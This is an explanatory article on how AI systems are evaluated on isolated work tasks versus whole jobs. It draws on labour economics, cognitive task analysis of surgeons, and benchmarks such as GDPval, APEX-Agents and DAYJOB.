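# Testing AI on Whole Jobs and on Single Tasks

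## What is the difference between a test of tasks and a test of a job?

Most tests of what work AI systems can do consist of tasks. A task is a piece of work with a stated goal and an end, such as drafting one contract or reconciling two ledgers. A job is everything that a person in a position is responsible for over time, whether or not anyone has written it down. It includes deciding which tasks need doing, so a system can do well on tasks taken from a job and still be unable to do the whole job. People who study AI disagree about how much testing a system on tasks reveals about its ability to do a job.

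### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems on the same material. Early benchmarks for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consisted mostly of questions whose answers a program could check against a key. Work doesn't fit this format well because it usually produces something another person will use, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a 3D model. Testers call this product the deliverable. To grade it, they often write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and an expert or a second AI model checks the deliverable against each one.

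The system under test in such cases is usually an agent, meaning an AI model that takes many steps on its own, using tools such as files, a browser or a terminal (a window for typed commands). The model chooses each action, and the software around it, called the scaffold, carries the action out, gives the model instructions and keeps a record of what has happened so far. *Work Agents*, a survey of the field by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), calls this software the harness and counts the model and harness together as the agent. A test score therefore reflects both. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review by Brand and Burnham (2026) for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes design projects that models had to carry out on a Linux desktop. Photoshop does not run there, so the models used a less capable substitute.

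### How a job became a list of tasks

The habit of breaking jobs into tasks comes from economics. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) set out to explain why computer use and demand for educated workers had risen together. They took a "machine's-eye" view of work, treating it as a series of tasks and asking which ones a computer could do. They concluded that computers could do routine tasks, for which a programmer can write out the rules in full. These included much of the work of bookkeepers and telephone operators, but not driving through city traffic or reading the scrawl on a cheque. People do these last two things without being able to state the rules they follow, which the paper illustrates with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell."

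Their model of production is short:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta}\, L_N^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

$Q$ is output, $L_R$ is routine labour, $L_N$ is nonroutine labour and $C$ is computer capital. Routine labour and computers are added together, so a unit of one replaces a unit of the other, and as computers get cheaper, the pay for routine work falls too. Nonroutine labour enters the formula separately. An extra unit of it adds $\beta\,((L_R + C)/L_N)^{1-\beta}$ to output, which grows as $C$ grows. A machine can therefore take over some of the tasks in a job and make the person who does the others more valuable.

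Machines now drive through city traffic and read handwriting, so the line that Autor and colleagues drew in 2003 has moved, but their way of thinking has lasted. In *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, Autor (2013) defined a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for doing tasks. He treated occupations as bundles of tasks, with employers assigning each task to the worker or machine that does it at the lowest cost. New tasks, he wrote, usually go to people first, because people can improvise when something unfamiliar turns up, and then to machines once somebody has codified the work.

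Applying the model requires a list of tasks. For the United States, the usual choice is O*NET, a database sponsored by the Department of Labor and updated every quarter. Mercor, a company that sells evaluation data, counted 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks in O*NET for its 2026 *A benchmark map of the US economy*, including 22 tasks for lawyers. The newest release of O*NET has 18,838 tasks. Mercor matches the items in AI benchmarks to these tasks to see which parts of the economy the benchmarks cover. Brand and Burnham note that OpenAI also used O*NET to pick the 44 occupations for GDPval, its benchmark of digital work.

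O*NET's *Task Statements* file separates core tasks, with a relevance of at least 67% and a mean importance rating of at least 3.0, from supplemental ones. The statements are broad. Some of those for lawyers, such as drafting wills and contracts, describe work that produces a finished document, but others, such as "supervise legal assistants", describe standing duties with no end. A standing duty is not a task in the sense defined above, so a tester who wants to include one has to invent an occasion, a set of files and an end point.

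Autor had different reservations about such lists. A single description per occupation hides the differences among the people in it, and it goes out of date. In Germany between 1979 and 1999, most of the change in what workers did happened within detailed occupations, so a fixed list would miss it. A test drawn from the list therefore samples an averaged and somewhat outdated version of the job.

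### One job, five tests

A fund accountant keeps the books of investment funds, values their holdings and prepares reports for clients. A tester could use tests of five sizes to examine whether an AI can do this job. At each size, it matters what the tester has decided in advance. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) ask testers to record the materials, the tools, the role and the stage at which the work begins, since a tester who hands over a selected set of documents has already done the work of selecting them.

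The smallest unit is a question. For example, a tester shows the AI a price screen that quotes a South African share at 261.200 with the currency code ZAr, and asks for the price in rand. ZAr means cents, so the answer is 2.612. The tester has fixed the source, what to look for and the form of the answer, so the AI only has to read the screen and divide by 100. Real questions can be much harder. Hua and colleagues describe one from OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark built on old US Treasury bulletins. The AI has to find monthly defence spending figures reported in 1940 and 1953, adjust for inflation and return a number, and it is scored only on that number.

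*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of healthcare and finance work, puts that same price screen inside a task. A colleague is about to send a new client the first reports on its fund and asks, in a few lines, whether there is any reason not to. The AI gets 13 files, including the firm's pricing rules, price lists from several sources, reports exported from the accounting system and two emails. The request contains no hint about cents, but somebody has entered a price in cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears in the reports as $26 million.

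The rubric for this task has 20 criteria. The AI's memo must identify the error, put the overstatement at about $25.7 million and advise holding the reports until someone corrects the error. It must recognise that entering prices by hand was a weakness in the firm's controls. It must also not flag another share as an error, because that share has been through a stock split and is priced correctly.

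In this test, the tester has set the request, the files, the type of deliverable and the criteria in advance, and reviewers have confirmed that the files are enough to solve the problem. The AI has to find the problem and judge how serious it is. It does not have to think of checking the reports, because a colleague asked it to, and it cannot ask the colleague questions. Task tests vary a lot in how much detail they give. Requests in the public part of GDPval average 337 words, while Finley and colleagues report an average of 81 words for their finance tasks.

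A project is a complete commission. Suppose the new client pays an agreed fee for the whole set-up, which means loading the portfolio, assigning a price source to each holding, and producing and delivering the first reports. The tester fixes the brief, the materials and the standard of comparison. The AI decides how to divide the commission into steps, what order to take them in and when the result is good enough to hand over. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 freelance projects from the platform Upwork, follows this pattern. Brand and Burnham explain that each package holds a prompt based on the client's original brief, the input files and the product that the freelancer delivered, which human judges compare with the AI's. The freelancers reported an average of 29 hours per project. The benchmark leaves out the exchange of questions and drafts with the client, which is an ordinary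 part of freelance work.

Making a project longer does not by itself make it a job. Xu and colleagues separate openness and persistence, two properties that are easy to confuse with length. Openness is how much the agent has to find out for itself, before and during the work. Persistence concerns when the agent's responsibility ends. A very long piece of work can end at delivery, while a duty to keep a service running properly may take a few minutes a week and last three months. Questions, tasks and projects all end at delivery, or at least the tests of them do.

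A test of a job gives the AI a role to hold for weeks. For example, the AI might take charge of several funds in a simulated firm for a simulated quarter. Prices come in daily, a broker corrects a figure a week late, a client complains, and the month-end close is due whether or not anyone sends a reminder. The tester designs the firm, its rules and the tools, and sets the length of the run and the measure of success, such as the number of wrong valuations that reach clients. The AI decides what to do each morning, and a mistake from the first week is still in the books in the fifth. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a test of this kind, in which an agent runs a start-up for 500 simulated days through databases, management tools and social media. The agent can observe only part of the market, and the effects of its decisions arrive late. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu built the test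 because agents had become proficient at short, isolated tasks, while the combination of skills that real problems demand had gone largely untested.

In the largest test, an actual fund administrator gives the AI the accountant's job. The employer sets permissions, a budget and perhaps a review date, but nobody scripts what clients, auditors and colleagues do. The AI faces unnoticed tasks, which no list or request names, and part of the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together make up a sizeable part of real work. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives an existing example outside finance, Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. Such a test is clearly realistic, but wrong reports would go to real investors, and a second system could not be tested on the same year's events.

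### The case for each kind of test

If an AI fails the task with the fund reports, the rubric shows whether it overlooked the cents or noticed them and advised sending the reports anyway, and a developer can work on either fault. Another system can later attempt the same 13 files. Finley and colleagues give every system five attempts at each task, which helps to distinguish reliable success from luck. When a café loses money, the cause is much harder to identify. It may be the agent's pricing, the location or the weather, and one café is too few to tell. The economists' model also supports task tests. If a job is a bundle of tasks, a tester who finds that one is missing can add it, even if it is something like "Check the prices although nobody asked".

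Supporters of job tests can start from the same model and reach the opposite conclusion. In Autor's account, people keep the work that is new or that nobody has codified. A tester who writes a task codifies it by choosing the goal, collecting the files and deciding what counts as done. On this view, the test leaves out the part of the job for which an employer still wants a person.

Brand and Burnham accept much of this. They expect scores on task and project benchmarks to rise as AI becomes more useful, but think even very high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions. Workers would do less of the execution and spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

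Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) adds an example from its author's office, where staff prepare for podcast interviews mostly by thinking up questions. If an AI wrote better questions than they do, the hard part would be the recording itself, where someone has to understand an answer and follow it up on the spot. The article warns that forecasts of the form "job X is just doing Y" are premature, because people often discover the next obstacle only when they reach it. It concedes, however, that benchmarks have to run quickly and regularly, which pushes testers towards clean tasks with a definite end.

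So the dispute is more about how much work the task list leaves out, and whether that work changes, than about what either test measures. If the omitted work is small and stable, testers can add it item by item. If it is large, or if new work keeps appearing as machines take over the old, the list will always be incomplete. The task model cannot show which is true, because it takes the set of tasks as given and does not explain how to compile it.

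### Which decisions depend on the answer

Employment forecasts depend on whether firms will still want to employ people in a job, and task scores can help predict this only with an added assumption about the rest of the job. Task scores are a better guide to how workers' hours will shift between tasks within a job. In 2013, Autor cautioned against confident forecasts of the "future of work" based on a modest understanding of how tasks move between people and machines. His caution also applies to forecasts based on benchmark scores.

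Which test a buyer needs depends on how it plans to use the AI. A fund administrator that wants draft memos, with an accountant reading each one, can rely on a task test, preferably one that uses files like its own. Before leaving the accountant's post empty, it would need evidence from testing the AI in a role or a real position, because in the task test a colleague, not the AI, thought to ask about the reports.

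Safety thresholds are levels of capability at which an AI developer commits to stronger precautions. A task test is the right instrument when the fear is that a system could break into a computer network, because completing that one task does the damage. But some thresholds address the fear that AI could take over AI research and accelerate its own development, which is much closer to a researcher's whole job. Epoch AI regards benchmarks of AI research as a possible early warning of such runaway growth. It also notes that if a system can improve through repeated attempts, its first scores on a developer's pre-release tests don't show the limit of what it will later be able to do. Task scores could then understate, rather than overstate, how well the system will eventually do the job.

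## Which parts of a job does a list of tasks leave out?

A list of the fund accountant's tasks might include "check client reports", but it would not show which reports to suspect or when to check them. Such decisions come before or between the listed tasks, so people who compile lists tend to miss them.

For Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* (2025), Steve Newman consulted people from AI labs, universities and companies, took examples ranging from running a business to planning a child's summer, and asked where an AI would struggle. The abilities he identified include judgement, memory and awareness of one's own limits. Some, such as creativity, matter just as much in ordinary stated tasks. The others are needed mainly for work that nobody states. That work can be sorted by what a person does into seven kinds of unnoticed task.

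### Seven kinds of unnoticed task

A list of tasks leaves out choosing what to work on. Someone who starts a business has to pick an idea, divide money and time among competing needs, and decide whether to stick with a plan or drop it. By the time a tester writes a task, somebody has already made these choices.

A list of tasks also leaves out the work of finding out what a request means. Someone planning a child's summer has to learn what the child enjoys, which camps have places and what the parents care about most. Nobody supplies all this at once, so the planner has to decide what to ask and what to assume without checking.

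Noticing that something is wrong is hard to put on a list of tasks because nobody can schedule it. An accountant assigned only to copy a price into a report might stop because the price looks a hundred times too high. The Second Thoughts essay also includes noticing problems in one's own work, such as repeating the same error.

A list of tasks also leaves out recovering from surprises. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* describes a lawyer who is about to settle a dispute between siblings over a trust when the client suddenly wants to go to court. "Negotiate settlements" and "prepare for trial" could both appear on a list of legal tasks, but the list would not cover switching from one to the other while keeping the client's confidence.

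Newman's example of a support specialist at a software company shows two more parts of a job that a task list leaves out. The specialist has to decide when to pass a problem on, whom to ask for help, and exactly what to ask so as not to waste the helper's time. The specialist also has to learn the workplace's common problems, its internal documents, and the features and bugs that arrive with each release.

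The last kind is coordinating with others. The summer plan depends on the schedules of friends, relatives and carers, who answer at different times, and one late answer can undo three arrangements. Some lists do include such work. O*NET, for example, lists "supervise legal assistants", but it doesn't specify when an assistant needs supervising or what to do about it.

Newman expected the AI systems of early 2025 to struggle in all the areas the essay describes. AI has improved a lot since then, so the forecast should be checked against newer evidence. The sorting describes the work rather than the AI systems, so it does not depend on the forecast.

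### Why people cannot simply list everything they do

A list of tasks is incomplete partly because people cannot fully describe what they do well. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with the example of a cyclist, who keeps upright through a pattern of small muscular acts without being able to name them, and who may ride well with a wrong theory of balance. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. It includes intellectual skills too. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but has to practise at the bedside to recognise the disease in a patient.

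Polanyi explained this by distinguishing what people attend to from what they rely on. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the bat, and if he looks at the bat, he misses the stroke. Experts who try to watch the details of their own work therefore disrupt the performance they want to describe. An outside observer can identify some of the details, but Polanyi thought such studies were always incomplete. Someone who has learned the fragments of a skill "must also discover the knack of coordinating them effectively". By analogy, a worker could master every task on a list and still lack the knack of combining them.

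Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, used the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the way tacit knowledge had limited what computers could be programmed to do. The examples ranged from breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl to forming a hypothesis. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, accepted that this limit largely no longer applied to AI. AI learns from examples instead of written rules, and Autor judged it "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge".

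So an AI may learn to do work that nobody can describe, which makes the paradox much less of an obstacle to building AI than it used to be. It is still more of an obstacle to testing AI, because someone has to decide what the test will contain and what counts as success.

A task that relies on tacit knowledge can still be listed, though. Most cyclists can't explain how they ride a bicycle, but they can name the activity, and a tester can easily see whether they fall off. Decisions are harder to list when skilled people make them without noticing.

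### How much experts omit

Researchers have measured how often experts leave things out when they describe their work, mostly by studying surgeons. They use cognitive task analysis, a structured interview in which an analyst takes an expert through a procedure and asks what the expert noticed and decided at each point. They then compare the result with the expert's unaided account to see what the account left out.

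Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (*Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, 2008) filmed three surgeons teaching colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, to junior doctors. The researchers asked the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. They then used the films to interview the surgeons, and drew up a checklist of 26 essential steps and a list of decision points (the paper gives both 14 and 16 as the number). The decision points included judging how hard one can push without causing harm and whether the patient is tolerating the procedure.

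The three surgeons, whom their department regarded as outstanding teachers, had mentioned 61%, 46% and 50% of the steps while teaching. They had explained how to do 50%, 30% and 26% of the steps, and had described 43%, 25% and 38% of the decision points.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar experiment on cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the neck. This time the researchers also interviewed three other surgeons to get a fuller list for comparison. The three surgeons who taught the procedure omitted 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions on that list. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt (a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury) into the main artery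 of the thigh. Four described it from memory, five had instruments and visual aids, and one went through the structured interview. The four who relied on memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions.

Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, draw a general rule from results like these: experts leave out about 70% of their decisions when they describe a task. The evidence for this figure is limited. The surgical studies involved three to ten surgeons each and shared some of their researchers, and the cricothyrotomy study counted only five decisions. In the colonoscopy study, one analyst did all the interviews, and there was no agreed list of steps to check them against. This research doesn't establish a percentage for accountants or lawyers.

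The evidence closest to office work comes from *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?* (Feldon, 2010). In the study, psychology researchers of varying experience designed simulated experiments, analysed the data and explained how they were solving the problems. Their explanations were largely inaccurate, and more often so when the thinking was more abstract, as in assessing a situation.

All three colonoscopists left out a larger share of the decisions than of the steps when they described their procedure, and the cricothyrotomy teachers likewise left out a larger share of the decisions than of the actions. A tester who asks experts what their work involves can therefore expect them to cover the visible actions better than the judgements that connect them. The researchers also asked only about single procedures that already had a name, not about the rest of a surgeon's week.

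### Work that holds other work together

Social scientists who watched people at work reached a related conclusion. Suchman (1983) studied office procedures and treated the gap between a written procedure and the work of carrying it out as permanent. A rule is written in general terms, so somebody has to decide how it applies to each case. Suppose a fund administrator requires its accountants to confirm any unusual price with a second source. They still have to judge which prices are unusual, and what to do if the second source is a week old. Further rules could settle both points, but someone would have to interpret those rules too, and Suchman called the attempt to remove all such incompleteness "an endless task".

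Sociologists use the term articulation work for the effort of fitting separate tasks and people together, and of getting things back on track when a plan fails. *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999) discusses it as one kind of hidden work. Work can be hidden because the worker is ignored, as when a household treats a cleaner as a "non-person", or because people no longer notice the work even though they can see the worker. Talking About Organizations, a podcast about research on organisations, warns that designers of automated systems may build them around the work they recognise and overlook the rest.

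*A Web on the Wind*, the introduction to the same journal issue, adds that even workers themselves are not always aware of their own expertise. They may also have reasons to keep quiet about it. According to AcaWiki's *Making Work Visible*, a summary of a later article by Suchman, exposing service work can provoke questions and criticism. An employer's list may therefore lack items that the staff know about.

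The anthropologist Julian Orr spent time with Xerox's photocopier technicians and described them in *Talking about Machines* (1996). The technicians met many faults that the company's manuals did not cover. They diagnosed these by telling one another stories about earlier breakdowns, often over a meal, and they worked hard to understand how customers used the machines. A list of their tasks would probably have included repairing copiers but left out the storytelling and the work of understanding customers.

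Trade unions have long made use of the difference between a job and its written rules. In a work-to-rule, employees do exactly what their contracts and written procedures require and nothing else, and the service slows down. This shows that employers depend on staff using their discretion, although the delay does not measure unlisted work alone, because some of it comes from safety checks that staff normally skip.

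### Obstacles that appear only when others have gone

A list of tasks can leave out some work because that work does not yet limit how much gets done. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who wrote the article about podcast interviews, tested AI on three real office tasks and forecast that it would probably be able to do all three by about early 2029. Ho did not expect to lose the job then, but expected the remaining work to shift towards managing several AIs, dealing with their odd weaknesses and developing ideas. Some of that work was hardly part of the job when Ho made the forecast.

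A model that Autor mentions in the 2014 paper helps to explain why such obstacles stay hidden. In what economists call O-ring production, the failure of any one step ruins the whole product. If the steps succeed independently with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, the whole succeeds with probability

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If a piece of work has three listed steps and one unlisted step, and an AI succeeds at each half the time, it completes the whole in about 6% of attempts. If it were perfect at the unlisted step, it would complete 12.5%, a difference that a small trial could easily miss. If the AI then improves to 99% on each of the listed steps alone, it completes the whole in about 49% of attempts, compared with 97% if it were also perfect at the unlisted step. Nearly all the remaining failures come from the unlisted step. The AI is no worse at that step than before,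 but the step made little difference to the completion rate when the AI failed so often at the others.

Ho warns about the claim that "job X is just doing Y". If Y is a necessary part of the job, AI can't do the whole job before it can do Y, and any obstacle that remains after that will delay it further. Ho adds that human intuition is a poor guide to the next obstacle, because AI often does well at what people find hard and badly at what they find easy.

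The argument implies that the forecast is too early, but not by how much. Ho thought obstacles can keep shifting for a surprisingly long time, but called this a "strong opinion, loosely held" and expected AI to overcome the last of them eventually. One general improvement in AI might also remove several obstacles at once, including some that nobody has noticed yet, in which case the forecast would be only slightly early.

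### Can testers add what is missing?

Defenders of task lists can reply that a tester can add any missing task once somebody has found it. The surgical research supports this reply, because the colonoscopy checklists came from interviews with the same three surgeons whose teaching had been incomplete, so the missing knowledge was recoverable. Trainees can also learn this knowledge. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a meta-analysis, covers five studies that measured trainees' knowledge before and after such training. All five reported significant improvement, though without a control group. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites learning gains of 30–45% over instruction based on traditional task analysis.

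The time needed for analysis is one limit on how much of a job a task list can cover. Sullivan and colleagues needed about 30 hours to analyse a single procedure, and they cite 30 to 35 hours as typical for each hour of expertise. Much of a working year is repetition, but even a job with only 100 distinct hours of skilled work would take 3,000 hours or more to analyse, which is well over a year of full-time work for one analyst.

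The interviews also miss steps. In the cricothyrotomy study, the surgeons described an average of 44% of the steps on the full list without prompting and 66% with prompting. Combining several experts' accounts recovers some of the missing steps, but not those that no expert mentions.

Writing a task down can also reveal a problem the AI was supposed to find. If the instruction is "check whether any price is in cents", the AI no longer has to notice the problem by itself. Testers can avoid this by putting the problem in the files and leaving it out of the request, as Finley and colleagues did with the South African share, but this only works for problems the testers have thought of.

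A list of tasks may also leave out the role each task plays in the job. In *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, Autor asks whether economists can keep treating AI as something that automates tasks or need "a richer notion of jobs". The distinction makes no difference in the simplest models, but it matters when jobs bundle tasks, because the same task can then play different roles in different occupations. A data clerk who checks a price may finish by correcting a number, while a fund accountant may have to use the same check to decide whether a client's reports go out.

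The reply therefore works for each previously unnoticed task that somebody has now identified, but it does not show that a list will ever be complete. Better interviews would not help with work that does not exist yet, such as looking after AI systems whose weaknesses nobody has seen. People have to do that work for a while before anyone can describe it, and a test based on their description can only be written after that.

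## What do tests of isolated tasks show, and why are they the most common?

Most benchmarks of work test isolated tasks, even though any list of tasks leaves out part of a job. In OpenAI's GDPval, a prominent example, experts compare deliverables from AI models with those from experienced professionals. AI scores on GDPval nearly doubled within a year of its release in 2025. The meaning of that rise depends on how OpenAI built and graded the test.

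### How OpenAI built GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, journalists and industrial engineers. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. The paper took about five occupations from each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, choosing the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An AI model labelled every O*NET task in an occupation as digital or not, and the occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it after weighting.

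People from these occupations wrote the tasks. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants and required at least four years of experience, though the average was 14. Each expert turned a piece of real work into a request, often with reference files, and supplied the finished work a professional would deliver. An AI model flagged tasks that looked too simple or off topic. At least three people then reviewed each task, and one of them, from the same occupation, had to confirm that a colleague could complete it with the information provided.

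The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. They take a professional about seven hours on average, although half take four hours or less and the longest takes 605 hours. Brand and Burnham describe one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The AI gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. It must look up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and return a spreadsheet.

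OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and used them to compare models. For each task, an expert in the occupation read the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, including a professional's. The usual score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's deliverable wins or ties. Each model did every task three times and three experts graded each result, so a model's score is based on 1,980 comparisons.

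The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because some models had a recognisable style and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The experts also disagreed fairly often. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders scored 71% on a measure of agreement where picking winners at random would score 50%. One expert's verdict is therefore weak evidence about a deliverable, but an average over nearly two thousand verdicts is much steadier.

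### Scores from 2025 to 2026

In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. It did particularly well on layout and appearance, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties). In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for the new model and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

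Even with a score of 84.9%, the graders preferred the professional's deliverable in about 15% of comparisons. The score doesn't mean that 85% of the AI's deliverables were correct, because the professional's version may also contain mistakes. Hindsight may have helped the newer models a little. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed. One task asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

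*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for its next major model, has no GDPval score in its tables. It includes other tests of professional work that left more room to improve, such as AutomationBench, on which Astra scored 41.4%. More recent results on GDPval's 220 public tasks come from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which compares models' deliverables with one another rather than with a professional's. Claude Opus 5.5 is first on the company's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, with 1,866 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. These ratings cannot be converted into a rate of wins against people.

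### What happened when the requests got shorter

Requests in GDPval give a lot of guidance. To find out how much this mattered, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote versions that were on average 42% as long, leaving out where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Experts graded GPT-5's work on the shorter requests, and it did worse than on the originals, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

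Part of GPT-5's original score therefore depended on work that the person writing the request had already done. In an office, a manager does this work before handing over a task, or the worker does it afterwards. If a manager spends an hour finding the right figures and explaining the method, an employer should count that hour as part of the cost of using the AI.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the decline came from each omission. GPT-5 may have picked the wrong data, or presented the right data in a format the graders disliked. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report giving the short requests to professionals, who might also have done worse. They also used an early version of the public tasks, so the scores can't be compared directly with the main results.

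The original requests seem about as detailed as the ones professionals receive at work. The expert graders judged 89% of them to be about as clear as they would expect at work, and fewer than 3% to be too detailed. But the graders were judging requests that somebody had already written, so their answers don't show how much of a working week starts with such a request.

### Tasks among irrelevant files

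*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Mercor, requires the AI to do more of the searching. To build it, the researchers gave teams of former bankers, consultants and lawyers fictional projects lasting five to ten days. Team members took roles such as partner or associate, one expert played the client, and they exchanged emails and produced spreadsheets, reports and slides. The researchers kept all of this material, which gave them 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each. The experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could do with those files.

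In one APEX-Agents task, the agent has to report a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the share price implied by a valuation model and the earnings in a particular set of accounts. It first has to find both documents in a set of folders. Brand and Burnham note that the test's designers deliberately included duplicates, half-finished work and material from unrelated projects in these folders. They think this makes APEX-Agents a better measure than GDPval of whether an AI can start work in an unfamiliar place, though they can't tell how closely the artificial mess resembles a real one.

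An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion in the rubric (a "strict pass"), and rubrics average about four criteria. At launch in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best of eight models, passing 24.0% of attempts. By February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the record to 30%. The best scores at that time were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses much longer freelance projects.

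AI scores were lower on APEX-Agents than on GDPval, but length alone can't explain the difference, since APEX-Agents tasks take a professional about two hours and GDPval tasks take seven. Some of the difference probably comes from the messy folders. Some comes from the grading, since an agent that meets three of four criteria gets no credit under strict grading, while an imperfect deliverable can still win a GDPval comparison if the professional's is worse. The experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks also tried them on leading AI models and revised them to be harder. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work.

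Vidgen and colleagues ran every model eight times on every task. Gemini 3 Flash passed 36.7% of the tasks at least once but only 13.4% all eight times. On nearly a quarter of the tasks, therefore, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. An employer who tried the model once on one of those tasks would learn very little about how it would do the next time.

### Thousands of small tasks

GDPval and APEX-Agents cover selected occupations in depth. The research group MIT FutureTech instead tested a very large number of small tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to pick out the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, which came to 63% of the full O*NET list. A second AI model wrote concrete examples of each task in about 150 words, including all the necessary information.

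The researchers collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 O*NET tasks and 60,845 ratings. Across all models, 60% of answers were good enough to use without changes, and 27% were better than an average worker's. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. In the first version, from March 2026, Mertens and colleagues had just over 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings, and estimated a rise from about 50% to 65% on tasks that take three to four hours. They called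 those results preliminary, and the July version replaces them.

The study's most surprising result is how little the length of a task mattered. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings from all the models:

$$\Pr(\text{usable without edits}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.02\,-\,0.27\log_{10}T)}}$$

Here $T$ is the time a person needs, in minutes. The formula gives a success rate of 68% for a task of 10 minutes, 62% for 100 minutes and 55% for 1,000 minutes, which is about two working days. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found a much steeper decline in its tests of software and research tasks, with a coefficient of −1.08 compared with −0.27 here. With METR's coefficient, success would drop from 62% at 100 minutes to 35% at 1,000.

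Mertens and colleagues argue that the kind of work probably explains much of the difference, since METR's tasks, unlike theirs, usually have one right answer. They concluded that errors in the reported times would have to be implausibly large to explain it. But the design of the test may also have flattened the curve. A worker who reports that a task takes two days may be counting the time spent collecting facts, which the models were given in the 150-word description. The models were also told to answer in no more than 700 words, so even the long tasks required only a short answer.

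If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to succeed at 88–97% of such tasks by 2030. They describe this as a fast scenario, because the growth in computing power behind recent progress may slow. The forecast also covers only tasks like those in the study, which don't involve opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people.

### Why testers keep choosing isolated tasks

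Isolated tasks are attractive mainly because testers can repeat them as often as they like. Vidgen and colleagues collected 30,720 attempts. Professionals who did a sample of the tasks averaged 1.37 hours per task, so the attempts represent about 42,000 hours of human work, or 20 working years. Nobody could observe an AI in a real accountant's job for that long before deciding whether to use it. The large number of attempts also let the researchers work out which differences were too small to trust. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's lead of one percentage point over GPT-5.2 could easily have been chance.

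Running the tasks is cheap, but grading them may be expensive. Experts needed over an hour for each GDPval comparison, so grading one model thoroughly takes about 2,000 hours, or roughly one person's working year. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also trained an AI grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader was less reliable when judging OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because AI models tend to favor their own work.

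Rubrics make automatic grading more dependable. Vidgen and colleagues' AI judge agreed with human graders 98.5% of the time on 747 criteria. Agreement can be this high because each criterion is a short statement that is either true or false of the deliverable. Rubrics work well for checking a price-to-earnings ratio, but experts would find it much harder to write down in advance everything a letter needs to calm an angry client.

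Isolated tasks also allow fair comparisons between models if the rest of the setup is the same, but setups can easily differ. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of the tools that agents use, ran APEX-Agents with its own scaffold, an older version of the simulated software and each model's normal reasoning effort, whereas Mercor's public leaderboard uses the highest effort and the newest software. The researchers warn readers not to compare the two sets of scores. Brand and Burnham suspect that Mercor's original scaffold also held the models back, because it made them learn dozens of unfamiliar tools when they could probably have done the same things more easily by writing code.

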